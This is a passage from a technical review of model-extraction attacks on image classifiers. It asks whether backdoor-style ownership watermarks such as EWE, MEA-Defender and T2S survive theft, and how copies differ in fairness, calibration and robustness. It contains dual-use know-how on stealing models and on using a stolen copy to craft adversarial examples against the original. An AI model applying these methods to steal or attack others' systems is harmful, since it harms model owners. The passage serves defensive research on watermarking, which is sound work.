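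This difference doesn't show up in fidelity because Xiao and colleagues measure fidelity on the ordinary test set, which contains no trigger inputs. Adding them would hardly help. With 100 trigger inputs among the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, fidelity would be about 91.6% for the EWE copy and 91.1% for the Blend copy. The half-point gap between a copy whose watermark mostly survived and one whose watermark mostly disappeared would be about as large as the variation in fidelity between repeated runs of the EWE experiment.

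The ImageNette experiments show the same thing with different watermarks. MExMI copies of the EWE and margin-based originals had similar fidelities, 83.63% and 83.05%, but their watermark success rates were 60.16% and zero. So an owner who finds that a suspect model agrees closely with the original on ordinary pictures still has to test the trigger set, and a thief can't infer from high fidelity that the copy has the watermark.

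### Different answers for individuals and groups

A copy can differ from the original on ordinary inputs as well as on extreme cases like trigger inputs, and an average can hide these differences. Training on the same limited set of answers can produce different copies. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, argue that no attack based on such training can produce a copy that matches the original on every possible input. They developed a different attack that recovers the original's parameters directly to get an exact match.

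Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, examined how much copies with similar fidelity can differ. They used three tables of US census data to predict a person's income, employment or change of home, three sets of medical images (breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays), and one set of financial news to classify by sentiment. For each of the seven datasets, they trained one original and copied it with Knockoff and with a simpler attack that trains a copy on the probabilities the original returns for an auxiliary dataset. Neither these originals nor the others discussed from here on had a watermark, so the results don't show whether a watermark changes how these properties pass to a copy.

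The researchers switched off a random 1 to 10% of the finished copy's internal units, a technique called dropout, to produce slightly different models without repeating each theft many times. They sampled 5,000 such models at each of ten dropout rates on the census and medical data, and 500 on the text data. They compared these models with the copy using two main measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any one sampled model disagrees with the copy. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one sampled model disagrees with it.

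On chest X-rays, fidelity to the original stayed near 96% at every dropout rate. No sampled model disagreed with the copy on more than 4.35% of the X-rays, but ambiguity rose from about 30% to over 70% as dropout increased. On the income data, with dropout of 3% or less, some sampled models disagreed with the copy about 8 to 10% of the time, and ambiguity was between 20% and 74%.

Ambiguity depends heavily on the number of models sampled, so the figures are less alarming than they look. If 5,000 models each disagreed with the copy on a random 0.1% of inputs, ambiguity would exceed 99%, even though any two of the models would give nearly identical results. Something similar seems to have happened with the change-of-home data, where ambiguity reached 100% while discrepancy stayed close to zero. Discrepancy is the better guide for a thief who deploys one copy.

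In *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of producing several candidate copies and combining their predictions. They expected the differences between candidates to cancel out errors, but fidelity improved only marginally because the candidates tended to predict alike. This is compatible with the results of Baltz and colleagues, since models can agree on nearly all inputs and still differ on a few, which vary from model to model.

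Baltz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they gave every copy the same architecture as its original and explored only the models close to one copy. But their method could also overestimate the variation. Dropout disturbs a copy after the theft, so some of the variation may come from that disturbance rather than from what the thief failed to learn. Repeating the whole theft with different queries and starting parameters would separate the two.

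Even if the copy rarely disagrees with the original overall, the disagreements can affect a large share of a small group. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority, and the copy has a fidelity of 95%. If all 50 disagreements fall within the minority, the copy gives half of that group a different answer than the original does.

The researchers compared the predictions for white and Black people in the census data. One measure, statistical parity, is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Another, equal opportunity, is the same difference among people for whom a positive prediction would be correct. Both varied noticeably among the sampled models, most clearly on the income data. The paper also reports large variation on a second dataset, but identifies it as the employment data in the results and the change-of-home data in the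 discussion. The employment data is more likely, because the sampled models hardly disagreed about changes of home.

These comparisons show that a high-fidelity copy can still treat groups differently from the original. They cover only one pair of racial groups in one family of census datasets, and the researchers didn't test group fairness on images or text.

### Accuracy class by class, and calibration

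The same arithmetic applies to an image classifier's classes. If CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, a copy that is three points less accurate overall may have lost three points on every class, or thirty points on trucks alone.

The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which an owner trains a small network on the outputs of a larger one to save computing power. A soft-label thief does much the same without the owner's consent. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi, 2024) compared accuracy class by class on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Distillation significantly changed accuracy on up to 41% of the classes, even though each dataset has equal numbers of pictures per class and distillation often preserved overall performance. A thief's query data is usually worse than the data an owner uses for distillation, so the changes in a stolen copy could well be larger.

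Mohammadshahi also found that the effect on fairness depends on temperature, a training setting that spreads the larger network's probabilities more evenly over the classes as it increases. Higher temperatures made the small network fairer on two common measures of group fairness, sometimes fairer than the network it learned from. A thief who receives soft labels can apply the same setting by raising each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This doesn't work with hard labels, which give only the predicted class. A copy therefore won't necessarily be less fair than its original, and a thief with soft labels has some control over how fair it is.

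A thief who uses generated pictures can keep the generator from neglecting some classes. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) penalizes the generator for such neglect during training and reports that the penalty raised the copy's accuracy evenly across all classes. A thief who checks only average accuracy could miss the neglected classes.

Neither accuracy nor fidelity measures calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 80% of the pictures for which it gives its answer a probability of 80%. A hard-label thief never sees the original's probabilities, so it cannot imitate them. Baltz and colleagues leave open whether copies inherit the original's calibration, but they found that probabilities varied substantially among models sampled around a copy of the retinal-scan classifier, even where fidelity was about 92%. Two copies may therefore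 give the same answers with different degrees of confidence.

### Resistance to adversarial examples

Some owners protect their classifiers against adversarial examples by adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. This adversarial training takes a lot of computing power, much of which a thief would save if they could get the resulting robustness through queries.

In an early experiment, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that adversarial training, which protects against adversarial examples, made classifiers slightly easier to steal. They trained classifiers for photographs of house numbers with and without adversarial training, then attacked them with Knockoff, using unrelated ImageNet pictures and soft labels. The ordinary original was 96.14% accurate, and its copy reached 84.29% accuracy and 84.84% fidelity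 with 50,000 queries. One of the adversarially trained originals was 96.40% accurate, and its copy reached 86.76% accuracy and 87.37% fidelity with the same number of queries. With 15,000 queries the gap was larger, with 63.09% accuracy for the copy of the adversarially trained original and 57.17% for the copy of the ordinary one.

The researchers also found that copies of the adversarially trained originals were about as robust as the originals, and more robust than copies of ordinary classifiers. They present these results in charts without exact figures. They suggest that the altered pictures were made to fool the original, and so had less effect on a copy trained on other data. If so, the results are weaker evidence that the copies are robust, because an attacker who targeted the copy itself might have much more success.

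Later experiments give exact figures and show a clear loss. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack for a thief who has no pictures and receives only hard labels. A generator first makes pictures that the current copy assigns to chosen classes. The thief then alters each picture in small steps to make the copy's prediction as uncertain as possible, which moves the picture towards a boundary between classes. Finally, the thief gets the original's label for the altered picture and trains the copy on the pair. Adversarial examples work by pushing a picture across such a boundary, so a copy with the original's boundaries should resist them about as well as the original does.

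The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures and under AutoAttack, a standard set of methods for making adversarial examples. BEST is an earlier attack that needs real pictures related to the task.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Copy, new attack | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Copy, BEST | 67.31% | 28.33% |
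| CIFAR-100 | Original | 56.76% | 26.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | Copy, new attack | 51.94% | 19.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Copy, BEST | 28.33% | 14.59% |

On CIFAR-10, the copy made with the new attack kept 94% of the original's ordinary accuracy but only 82% of its accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 92% and 72%. The attack on CIFAR-10 took 38.4 million queries, nearly twice as many as DFME. Halving the number of queries lowered ordinary accuracy by two to four points and accuracy under AutoAttack by three to five.

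The thief could instead query the original in the usual way and then apply adversarial training to the copy. Yuan and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, querying it with a small set of CIFAR-100 pictures. The copy was slightly more robust than one trained on boundary pictures, with 22.58% accuracy on adversarial examples compared with 19.60%. But its ordinary accuracy was only 34.22%, compared with 49.38%, which would make it a much worse product.

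A copy that reproduces the original's boundaries also helps the thief attack the original. The thief uses white-box access to the copy to make adversarial examples, then sends them to the owner's service. In one test against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 original, examples made with the new attack's copy succeeded 24.59% of the time, compared with 31.25% for examples made with white-box access to the original itself. Examples made with a copy from DFME, an attack designed to steal accuracy alone, succeeded only 9.06% of the time, so that copy matched the original's boundaries much less closely.

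## Why does an ordinary watermark often fail to reach the copy?

The owner embeds an ordinary watermark by adding the trigger inputs to the training data and does nothing more to help it survive a theft. Such a watermark often disappears because the thief's queries don't reveal it, so a copy can match the original's answers to all of them and still lack the watermark. This explains the results with hard labels well, but it doesn't fully explain why soft labels and synthetic pictures sometimes carry an ordinary watermark into the copy. Some researchers think the main problem is that an exact imitation is hard to train.

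### A network small enough to check by hand

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, the paper that introduced EWE, illustrate the problem with a network that has only two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Ordinary inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The task is to answer 1 if $x_1+x_2$ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. The watermark is to answer 1 whenever $x_2=-1$, a value that never occurs in ordinary inputs. Original and copy both have the form

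$$\hat y=\sigma\big(w_1R(x_1+b_1)+w_2R(x_2+b_2)+w_3R(x_2+b_3)+b_4-1\big)$$

Here $R(z)=\max(0,z)$, so each of the three neurons passes on positive values and otherwise outputs zero. The function $\sigma$ turns the total in the brackets into a number between 0 and 1. The network answers 1 when that number is above 0.5, that is, when the total is positive. Jia and colleagues chose the original's parameters by hand, then trained the copy on the original's answers to ordinary inputs.

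| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ | $b_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the original's total is

$$x_1+2x_2-(x_2+2)+2-1=x_1+x_2-1$$

which is positive exactly when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1. The copy's total is $0.96x_1+1.08x_2-1$, which is nearly the same. The two networks disagree on only about 3% of ordinary inputs.

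At $x_2=-1$ the second neuron outputs 0 in both networks. The third neuron outputs 1 in the original and 0 in the copy, so the totals are

$$\text{original: } x_1+0-1+2-1=x_1 \qquad\qquad \text{copy: } 0.96x_1-1\le -0.04$$

The original's total is positive for any $x_1$ above 0, so it outputs 1, as the watermark requires. Although the copy has learned the task, its total is always negative. Even at $x_1=1$, $\sigma(-0.04)$ is only 0.49, so the copy outputs 0 and does not carry the watermark.

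Training the copy more accurately wouldn't have guaranteed a different result. Suppose $b_1=b_2=0$ and $b_3$ is at least 1. A copy then matches the original's output exactly on every ordinary input if $w_1=1$, $w_2+w_3=1$ and $b_4=-w_3b_3$. At $x_2=-1$ its total is $x_1-1-w_3$. With $w_3=-1$, as in the original, this equals $x_1$ and the copy has the watermark. With $w_3=0$ it equals $x_1-1$, which is negative for any $x_1$ below 1, so the copy lacks the watermark. The thief can't distinguish these two copies using ordinary queries, however many are sent and however precise the soft labels are.

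### An early demonstration on real classifiers

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, had already shown the same failure in real classifiers. They tested trigger sets of pictures with an added logo or text, pictures with an added fixed noise pattern, and abstract images. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they gave half the training pictures to the owner and the other half to the thief. On CIFAR-100 this split would have lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so they let the two sets overlap. The thief received only hard labels and trained each copy from random starting parameters. The copies had the same architecture as the originals, which they expected to help the watermark survive.

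| Dataset | Watermark | Accuracy lost in the theft | Copy's watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logo or text | 0.3 points | 9.6% |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.2 points | 8.5% |
| MNIST | Abstract images | 0.2 points | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logo or text | 3.7 points | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 2.4 points | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Abstract images | 3.0 points | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Abstract images | 1.2 points | 1% |

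Random guessing would score 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred, and all but one of the copies scored no better. The exception was the CIFAR-10 copy that scored 20% on abstract images. Shafieinejad and colleagues also count this as a successful removal, but their criterion requires the rate to fall to the guessing rate, so part of that watermark may have survived.

These results also undermined an argument by Molloy and colleagues, who had defended their watermarks partly by saying that stealing a classifier would take too many queries. They cited an attack on a small network that needed 100 queries per parameter and expected more complex networks to need even more. At that rate, stealing the CIFAR-100 classifier, which had 0.46 million parameters, would have taken 46 million queries, but Shafieinejad and colleagues needed 50,000.

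One explanation is that, during training, the original model learns to classify ordinary pictures correctly and separately memorises the owner's trigger inputs as exceptions, which ordinary queries don't reveal.

### Different neurons for triggers and ordinary inputs

Jia and colleagues looked for this separation inside a small network with 32 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST. Their triggers were digits with a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner. They recorded how often each neuron was active and found that the triggers activated different neurons than the ordinary digits did. The triggers also activated fewer neurons, probably because a square is easier to recognize than a digit. A deeper network showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that training had roughly divided the network into two submodels, one for the task and one for the watermark.

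If so, ordinary queries mostly activate the task's neurons, and the answers contain little information about the other neurons. Jia and colleagues then stole classifiers with ordinary watermarks, using the original's architecture and training pictures. On MNIST, the watermark success rate fell from 99.98% in the original to 0.31% in the copy, after subtracting the false-positive baseline. Accuracy fell only from 99.03% to 98.79%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the watermark success rate fell from 98.76% to 8.96%. The CIFAR-10 result is less informative because the original's rate was only 19.9%.

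The activation patterns show that the network processed triggers and digits separately, but they don't prove that this separation caused the copy to lose the watermark. A watermark can also disappear without it. In the two-input network, the third neuron is active on both ordinary inputs and triggers, and the copy still loses the watermark.

### The orthogonality theorem

Xiao and colleagues prove a related result for a linear model, which multiplies its input by a parameter matrix $\theta$ to get its output, so that $y=\theta x$. Suppose the thief's queries $x_{q,1},x_{q,2},\dots$ return the outputs $y_{q,1},y_{q,2},\dots$, and $y$ is the original's output on a trigger input $x$. They show that if every queried output is orthogonal to $y$ (at right angles to it, so that their dot product is zero), the copy can't reproduce $y$.

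The proof uses the standard way of estimating $\theta$ from the queries, the pseudoinverse. A copy estimated like this always gives a weighted sum of the outputs the thief has already seen:

$$\hat y=\sum_i c_i\,y_{q,i}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \hat y\cdot y=\sum_i c_i\,(y_{q,i}\cdot y)=0$$

But the dot product of a nonzero $y$ with itself is positive, so $\hat y$ can't equal $y$. For example, if every query returned an output of the form $(c,0)$, no weighted sum of those outputs could equal a trigger output of $(0,1)$.

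The theorem doesn't apply directly to a neural network, which has several layers and isn't linear. Its condition also rarely holds for a classifier's final outputs. If the triggers are labeled "frog", for example, the original model gives similar outputs for triggers and real frogs, which the thief's queries probably include. Xiao and colleagues therefore extend the idea to the internal layers, arguing that the watermark fails to transfer if triggers and queries have orthogonal representations in any layer. This argument is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

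The extension does fit the finding about separate neurons. In networks that use $R$, as many image classifiers do, a neuron's output is never negative, so two patterns of activity are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both. This is the complete form of the separation that Jia and colleagues observed.

To test the idea, Xiao and colleagues averaged the activations for triggers and for ordinary inputs, then measured the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 0 for orthogonal vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way. They used the lowest similarity across layers as their measure of entanglement. Across three watermarks and four other backdoors, copies made with ActiveThief kept more of the planted behaviour when entanglement was higher. For the backdoors, retention dropped sharply once entanglement fell below 0.3. The kind of trigger mattered less, since even the behaviour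 tied to a small sticker could pass to the copy if entanglement was high enough. This may explain why Blend, which has no special protection against theft, partly survived in the earlier MExMI copy.

This is a correlation across methods that also differ in other ways. High similarity in a single layer isn't enough. In the two-input original, the average hidden-layer activations for ordinary and trigger inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, but the watermark doesn't reach the copy.

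### Is the original simply hard to imitate?

In *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024), Zhu, Liang and colleagues argue instead that a copy loses the watermark mainly because training rarely makes it imitate the original faithfully, even when the copy is more accurate than the original. If the queries contain no triggers, a loose imitation is likely to miss the watermark.

For their own triggers, Zhu and colleagues use realistic pictures from an image generator, chosen because classifiers usually get them wrong. The owner trains the original to get them right. Because these triggers resemble ordinary pictures, Zhu and colleagues expect the original to process them in much the same way. They still consider the watermark hard to transfer, so they also train the original to be easier to imitate, for instance by making its outputs change less when part of a picture is missing. In their CIFAR-10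 test, the copy's accuracy on the triggers was 88.00 points higher than on a control set of similar pictures. The comparison with earlier watermarks can't isolate the effect of easier imitation, because both the trigger set and the training method changed.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the answers to the thief's queries strongly affect whether a watermark reaches the copy. MEA-Defender and the margin-based watermark survived well when the thief queried the original with its own training pictures. Zhu and colleagues noticed that both originals misclassified some of these pictures, including ones close to the triggers, so the thief's labels contained traces of the watermark. They removed every misclassified picture from the queries and repeated the theft.

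| Watermark on CIFAR-10 | Original's accuracy on the queries | Watermark success rate, all queries | Watermark success rate, misclassified queries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEA-Defender | 95.31% | 87.80% | 30.4% |
| Margin-based | 88.46% | 78.60% | 53.4% |

For MEA-Defender, removing fewer than 5% of the queries eliminated about two-thirds of the surviving watermark. Losing so little data is unlikely to have made the original much harder to imitate, so the drop was probably due to what the answers to those queries contained.

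Shafieinejad and colleagues made a similar observation in 2019 when they stole originals at different stages of training and found that the less accurate ones passed on more of the watermark. They concluded that a watermark can survive only through the original's inaccuracies. That is reasonable for their hard-label thief, who receives only the correct class whenever the original is right. With soft labels, the probabilities of the other classes can contain traces of the watermark even when the original's answer is correct. This may be how the rest of the watermark survived after Zhu and colleagues removed the misclassified queries.

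Some evidence does favour the imitation account. When Zhu and colleagues queried their CIFAR-10 original with CIFAR-100 pictures, the watermark success rate rose from 88% to 97%. The triggers look like CIFAR-10 pictures, so the rate should have fallen if only the similarity between queries and triggers mattered. The researchers suggest that an original's knowledge transfers more easily through pictures it wasn't trained on. Mei and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind with their own watermark. They tentatively suggest instead that learning to classify the training pictures partly offsets the watermark on those pictures.

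The two accounts differ on how well a copy without the watermark should match the original on the thief's queries. If it matches almost perfectly, the queries don't contain enough information to determine the watermark. If it matches poorly, and longer training improves both the match and the watermark, the difficulty of imitation is a better explanation. Researchers could also train two originals with the same trigger set and the same measured entanglement, but make only one easy to imitate. A higher watermark success rate in the copy of the easier original would support Zhu and colleagues.

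In a third test, a researcher, unlike a real thief, could start one copy from the original's parameters and another from random ones. If both matched the original equally well on the queries but only the first had the watermark, the queries would be compatible with a copy that has the watermark or one that lacks it, as they are in the two-input network. Both causes could also operate in the same theft. The queries can contain too little information to determine a single copy, and the training procedure then determines which one the thief gets.

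### What soft labels and synthetic pictures may carry

The June 2026 comparison by Mei and colleagues shows that an ordinary watermark sometimes reaches the copy. It includes an ordinary watermark called Content, which adds a fixed mark, such as a word, to ordinary pictures and assigns them all to one class. Every original model gave the assigned answer on 100% of its triggers, and the false-positive baselines were 0.10% or lower. The table gives the copies' watermark success rates, averaged over five trials.

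| Dataset | Knockoff, soft labels | Knockoff, hard labels | DFME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.20% | 0.00% | 84.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.69% | 0.00% | 72.03% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.07% | 0.00% | 65.11% |

The hard-label results fit the simple explanation. (Watermarks designed to survive theft did much better in the same test.) The 34.69% on CIFAR-100 needs a further explanation, because the soft-label and hard-label thieves drew their queries from the same pictures.

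The difference must come from the answers. Suppose the triggers are pictures with "TEST" written on them, all labelled "willow tree". A photograph of a bus with lettering on it might weakly activate the neurons that detect the word, raising the probability of "willow tree" from 0.001 to 0.004. The hard label would still be "bus", but a copy trained to match the probabilities could learn a weak association between lettering and willow trees. Over thousands of pictures, this might reproduce part of the watermark. This is a conjecture, and the comparison doesn't test it. It also requires ordinary pictures to slightly activate the original's response to the trigger. That doesn't happen in the two-input network, where soft labels contain no trace of the watermark.

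It also doesn't explain why soft labels carried so much more of the watermark on CIFAR-100 than on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the soft labels may have contained little more than the class, as they often do when the original model labels its own training pictures. CIFAR-100 has more classes that look alike, so its soft labels are probably more varied. But Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, and only 1.07% of the watermark survived there, so the number of classes can't be the whole reason. The Tiny-ImageNet experiment also used larger pictures and a different type of network, and either might have mattered.

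DFME preserved most of the watermark on all three datasets, possibly because its generator is trained to produce pictures on which the copy and the original disagree. Once the copy has learned the main task, the watermark may be one of the largest remaining disagreements, so the generator could start producing pictures that activate it, even if the thief doesn't know that a watermark exists. DFME's much larger number of queries may also help.

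The generator wouldn't have to reproduce the exact trigger. In the two-input example, the original outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is $-1$ or lower, while the copy outputs 0 throughout this region. A thief who tried negative values at random would soon find the disagreement and could train the copy to match the original there. Similarly, a watermark in an image classifier may affect many strange pictures that the owner never used as triggers.

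The Tiny-ImageNet figure needs particular caution because the DFME copy was only 11.78% accurate. A copy that poor might predict one class far too often, and if that were the assigned class, the watermark success rate would be high even if the copy hadn't kept the watermark. The false-positive baselines don't rule this out, since they come from properly trained classifiers. A better control would be a DFME copy of an original without a watermark. The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing because that copy was 89.32% accurate, so it can't have predicted one class for most pictures.

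Researchers could test the proposed explanation by saving DFME's synthetic pictures and training new copies on them, once with the original's soft labels and once with its hard labels. If the watermark survived in both copies, hard labels on these pictures would be enough to transfer it. If it survived only with soft labels, the thief would need the probabilities. Removing the pictures that most strongly activate the trigger's neurons would show whether the generator had found the watermark or spread traces of it across many queries.

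## How can a watermark be made to reach the copy?

The owner can control the original's answers but not how the thief trains the copy. Most designs therefore train the original so that its answers to ordinary pictures also contain information about the triggers. DAWN instead leaves the original unchanged and falsifies some of its answers. With soft labels, several designs now keep over 90% of the watermark while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Less of the watermark usually survives with hard labels, and the best results in reasonably accurate copies come from training the original against a simulated thief.

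### Entangling triggers with ordinary pictures

In EWE, the owner picks a source class and a target class, such as the digits 1 and 7, adds a small mark to some pictures of a 1, and trains the network to classify these triggers as 7. The training loss includes a term that discourages the network from processing triggers and ordinary pictures separately, so that the two become entangled. The mark mustn't make a 1 look like a 7, as a horizontal line near the top would, because an independently trained classifier might then also classify it as 7. EWE puts the mark where it affects entanglement most.

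The new term is the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how thoroughly two groups of points are mixed. Each point $x_i$ consists of the activations that picture $i$ of $N$ produces in one layer, and $y_i$ indicates whether that picture is a trigger or a real 7.

$$SNNL=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

Each exponential is near 1 when two points are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. The numerator sums these values over the other points in point $i$'s group, and the denominator sums them over all points other than $i$. The temperature $T$, which training adjusts, sets the distance at which two points count as close.

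Suppose there are two triggers and two real 7s on a line, with $T=1$. If the triggers are both at 0 and the 7s both at 3, nearly all of each point's closeness is to its own group, the fraction is almost 1, and the loss is about 0.0002. If all four points are at 0, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is $\log 3\approx1.10$. A larger value means more mixing, so EWE subtracts the term from the usual classification loss $L_{CE}$:

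$$L=L_{CE}-\kappa\sum_{l}SNNL^{(l)}$$

The sum runs over the network's layers, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of entanglement relative to accuracy. The owner trains on several ordinary batches with $\kappa=0$, then on one batch of triggers and real 7s with $\kappa>0$, and repeats.

Training a classifier to treat a marked 1 as a 7 can conflict with its main task, because a marked 1 looks much more like a plain 1 than like a 7. Jia and colleagues found the conflict worst in ResNets, whose shortcut connections pass a block's input straight to its output. For those networks, they took the triggers from a different dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

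The table gives their results for thieves who queried the original with its own training pictures. The watermark rates have the false-positive baseline subtracted, so they are lower than the measure used elsewhere would give. The last column compares EWE with an original that has an ordinary watermark.

| Dataset | Copy, ordinary watermark | Original, EWE | Copy, EWE | Accuracy cost of EWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
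| MNIST | 0.31% | 99.90% | 65.68% | 0.12 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.96% | 87.83% | 58.10% | 0.17 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 5.68% | 94.24% | 24.63% | 3.31 points |
| Speech Commands (audio) | 3.55% | 96.49% | 41.65% | 0.61 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.83% | 25.74% | 18.74% | 0.41 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.31% | 67.87% | 21.55% | 0.26 points |
| Average | 5.77% | 78.68% | 38.39% | 0.81 points |

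On CIFAR-10, the main problem was getting the watermark into the original. The copy kept nearly three-quarters of it, but the original gave the assigned answer to only about a quarter of the triggers. Later groups' measurements for EWE copies on this dataset ranged from 0.60% to 99.65%. *DynaMarks* (Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues, 2022) adds that EWE roughly doubles training computation and can severely reduce accuracy if the owner chooses its settings badly.

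### Triggers made from ordinary pictures

MEA-Defender tries to create entanglement through the design of its triggers. It combines pictures from two classes, such as a cat and a truck, and labels the result as a third class. The thief's queries will probably include cats and trucks, so the copy has to learn the features that make up the trigger, even if it never sees them together.

Estimates of how well this works vary. Nearly all of the watermark survived in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copies. But Mei and colleagues point out that the MEA-Defender paper reports 84.40% in one table and 71.05% in another for the same conditions, and when they ran its code, their results were lower than most of the published figures. Zhu and colleagues removed the misclassified queries and found that the watermark also depends on the original model's mistakes.

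The margin-based method assigns random labels to ordinary pictures, which serve as triggers. During training, it searches for the small changes to each trigger that are most likely to change the network's answer, and trains the network to keep the assigned label despite them. The original network then gives that label throughout a region around the trigger, and a thief's queries are more likely to fall in that region than on the trigger itself.

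Whether this helps seems to depend on the queries. Most of the watermark survived in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the thief queried the original model with its own training pictures. None survived in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, where the thief chose queries from a set of mostly unrelated pictures. The regions may be too close to particular training pictures for other queries to reach them, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

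### Rehearsing the theft

The owner can also simulate the theft during training and correct the original model whenever the simulated copy fails to learn the watermark. Mei and colleagues tested how much this helps, using triggers made from two classes, as in MEA-Defender, but without MEA-Defender's special loss. With soft labels on CIFAR-10, the copy's watermark success rate was 31.30% without the simulated theft and 99.73% with it.

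SSW, the 2023 method mentioned earlier, uses a simulated copy to correct the triggers and independent models to prevent false accusations. In each round, it adjusts the triggers, trains the original on them, and then trains the simulated copy on the original's outputs.

T2S keeps the triggers fixed and corrects the original's parameters instead. The owner starts with an original that already has an ordinary watermark, with parameters $\theta_T$, and a simulated copy that has none, with parameters $\theta_S$. The simulated copy takes one training step towards the original's soft labels on a batch of ordinary pictures:

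$$\theta_S'=\theta_S-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{KD}}{\partial\theta_S}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size and $L_{KD}$ is the average divergence between the two models' probabilities, which a soft-label thief also minimises. The owner then tests the updated copy on the triggers, where its classification loss, $L_{WM}$, is high if it doesn't give the assigned answers.

The owner needs to know how changing the original would reduce that loss. The original's parameters don't appear in the copy's answers directly, but they influenced the step that the copy has just taken. The chain rule therefore gives

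$$\frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial\theta_T}=\frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial\theta_S'}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta_S'}{\partial\theta_T},\qquad \frac{\partial\theta_S'}{\partial\theta_T}=-\lambda\frac{\partial^2L_{KD}}{\partial\theta_S\,\partial\theta_T}$$

The first factor describes how the copy should change to answer the triggers as assigned. The second describes how a small change to the original would have changed what the copy learned. The owner then updates the original:

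$$\theta_T\leftarrow\theta_T-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial\theta_T}+\alpha\frac{\partial L_{Utility}}{\partial\theta_T}\right)$$

$L_{Utility}$ is the original's loss on ordinary pictures, $\mu$ is another step size, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on accuracy. The simulated copy then takes another step, and the cycle repeats.

A linear model shows what the correction does. Suppose the two models answer an ordinary input $x$ with $\theta_T\cdot x$ and $\theta_S\cdot x$, and the copy's training step reduces half the squared difference between these answers. Its answer to a trigger $w$ then depends on the original's parameters as follows:

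$$\frac{\partial(\theta_S'\cdot w)}{\partial\theta_T}=\lambda\,(x\cdot w)\,x$$

The correction moves the original's parameters along $x$, so it changes the original's answer to the ordinary input. It has no effect if $x$ and $w$ are orthogonal, the same obstacle Xiao and colleagues identified in their theorem. In a deep network, training can also change the internal features so that triggers and ordinary pictures overlap more.

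The method works only as a final stage of training. When Mei and colleagues started with two untrained networks, the original was stuck at 36.47% accuracy after 30 epochs (passes through the training data). When they started with trained networks, most of the improvement in the copy's watermark came in the first epoch. One epoch on CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on one graphics card. However, computing the second derivatives takes a lot of memory, which could be a problem for larger models.

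#### Survival with soft and hard labels

Mei and colleagues compared EWE, two versions of SSW, and T2S under Knockoff. One version of SSW starts with trained networks, and the other trains them from scratch. The table gives the copies' watermark success rates.

| Dataset | Labels | EWE | SSW, pre-trained | SSW, from scratch | T2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 15.00% | 65.25% | 89.60% | 99.87% |
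| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 0.60% | 21.60% | 72.40% | 97.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft | 50.76% | 91.24% | 92.73% | 95.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard | 3.62% | 15.41% | 34.75% | 68.68% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Soft | 43.76% | 84.83% | 89.28% | 93.93% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Hard | 10.37% | 86.71% | 88.02% | 90.40% |

T2S has the highest rate in every row, though on Tiny-ImageNet its lead over SSW is small compared with the variation between runs. T2S's embedding loss was 0.51 points on CIFAR-10 and less on the other two datasets. Under DFME, all three rehearsal-based originals passed on at least 93.5% of the watermark, but ordinary watermarks also did fairly well against that attack.

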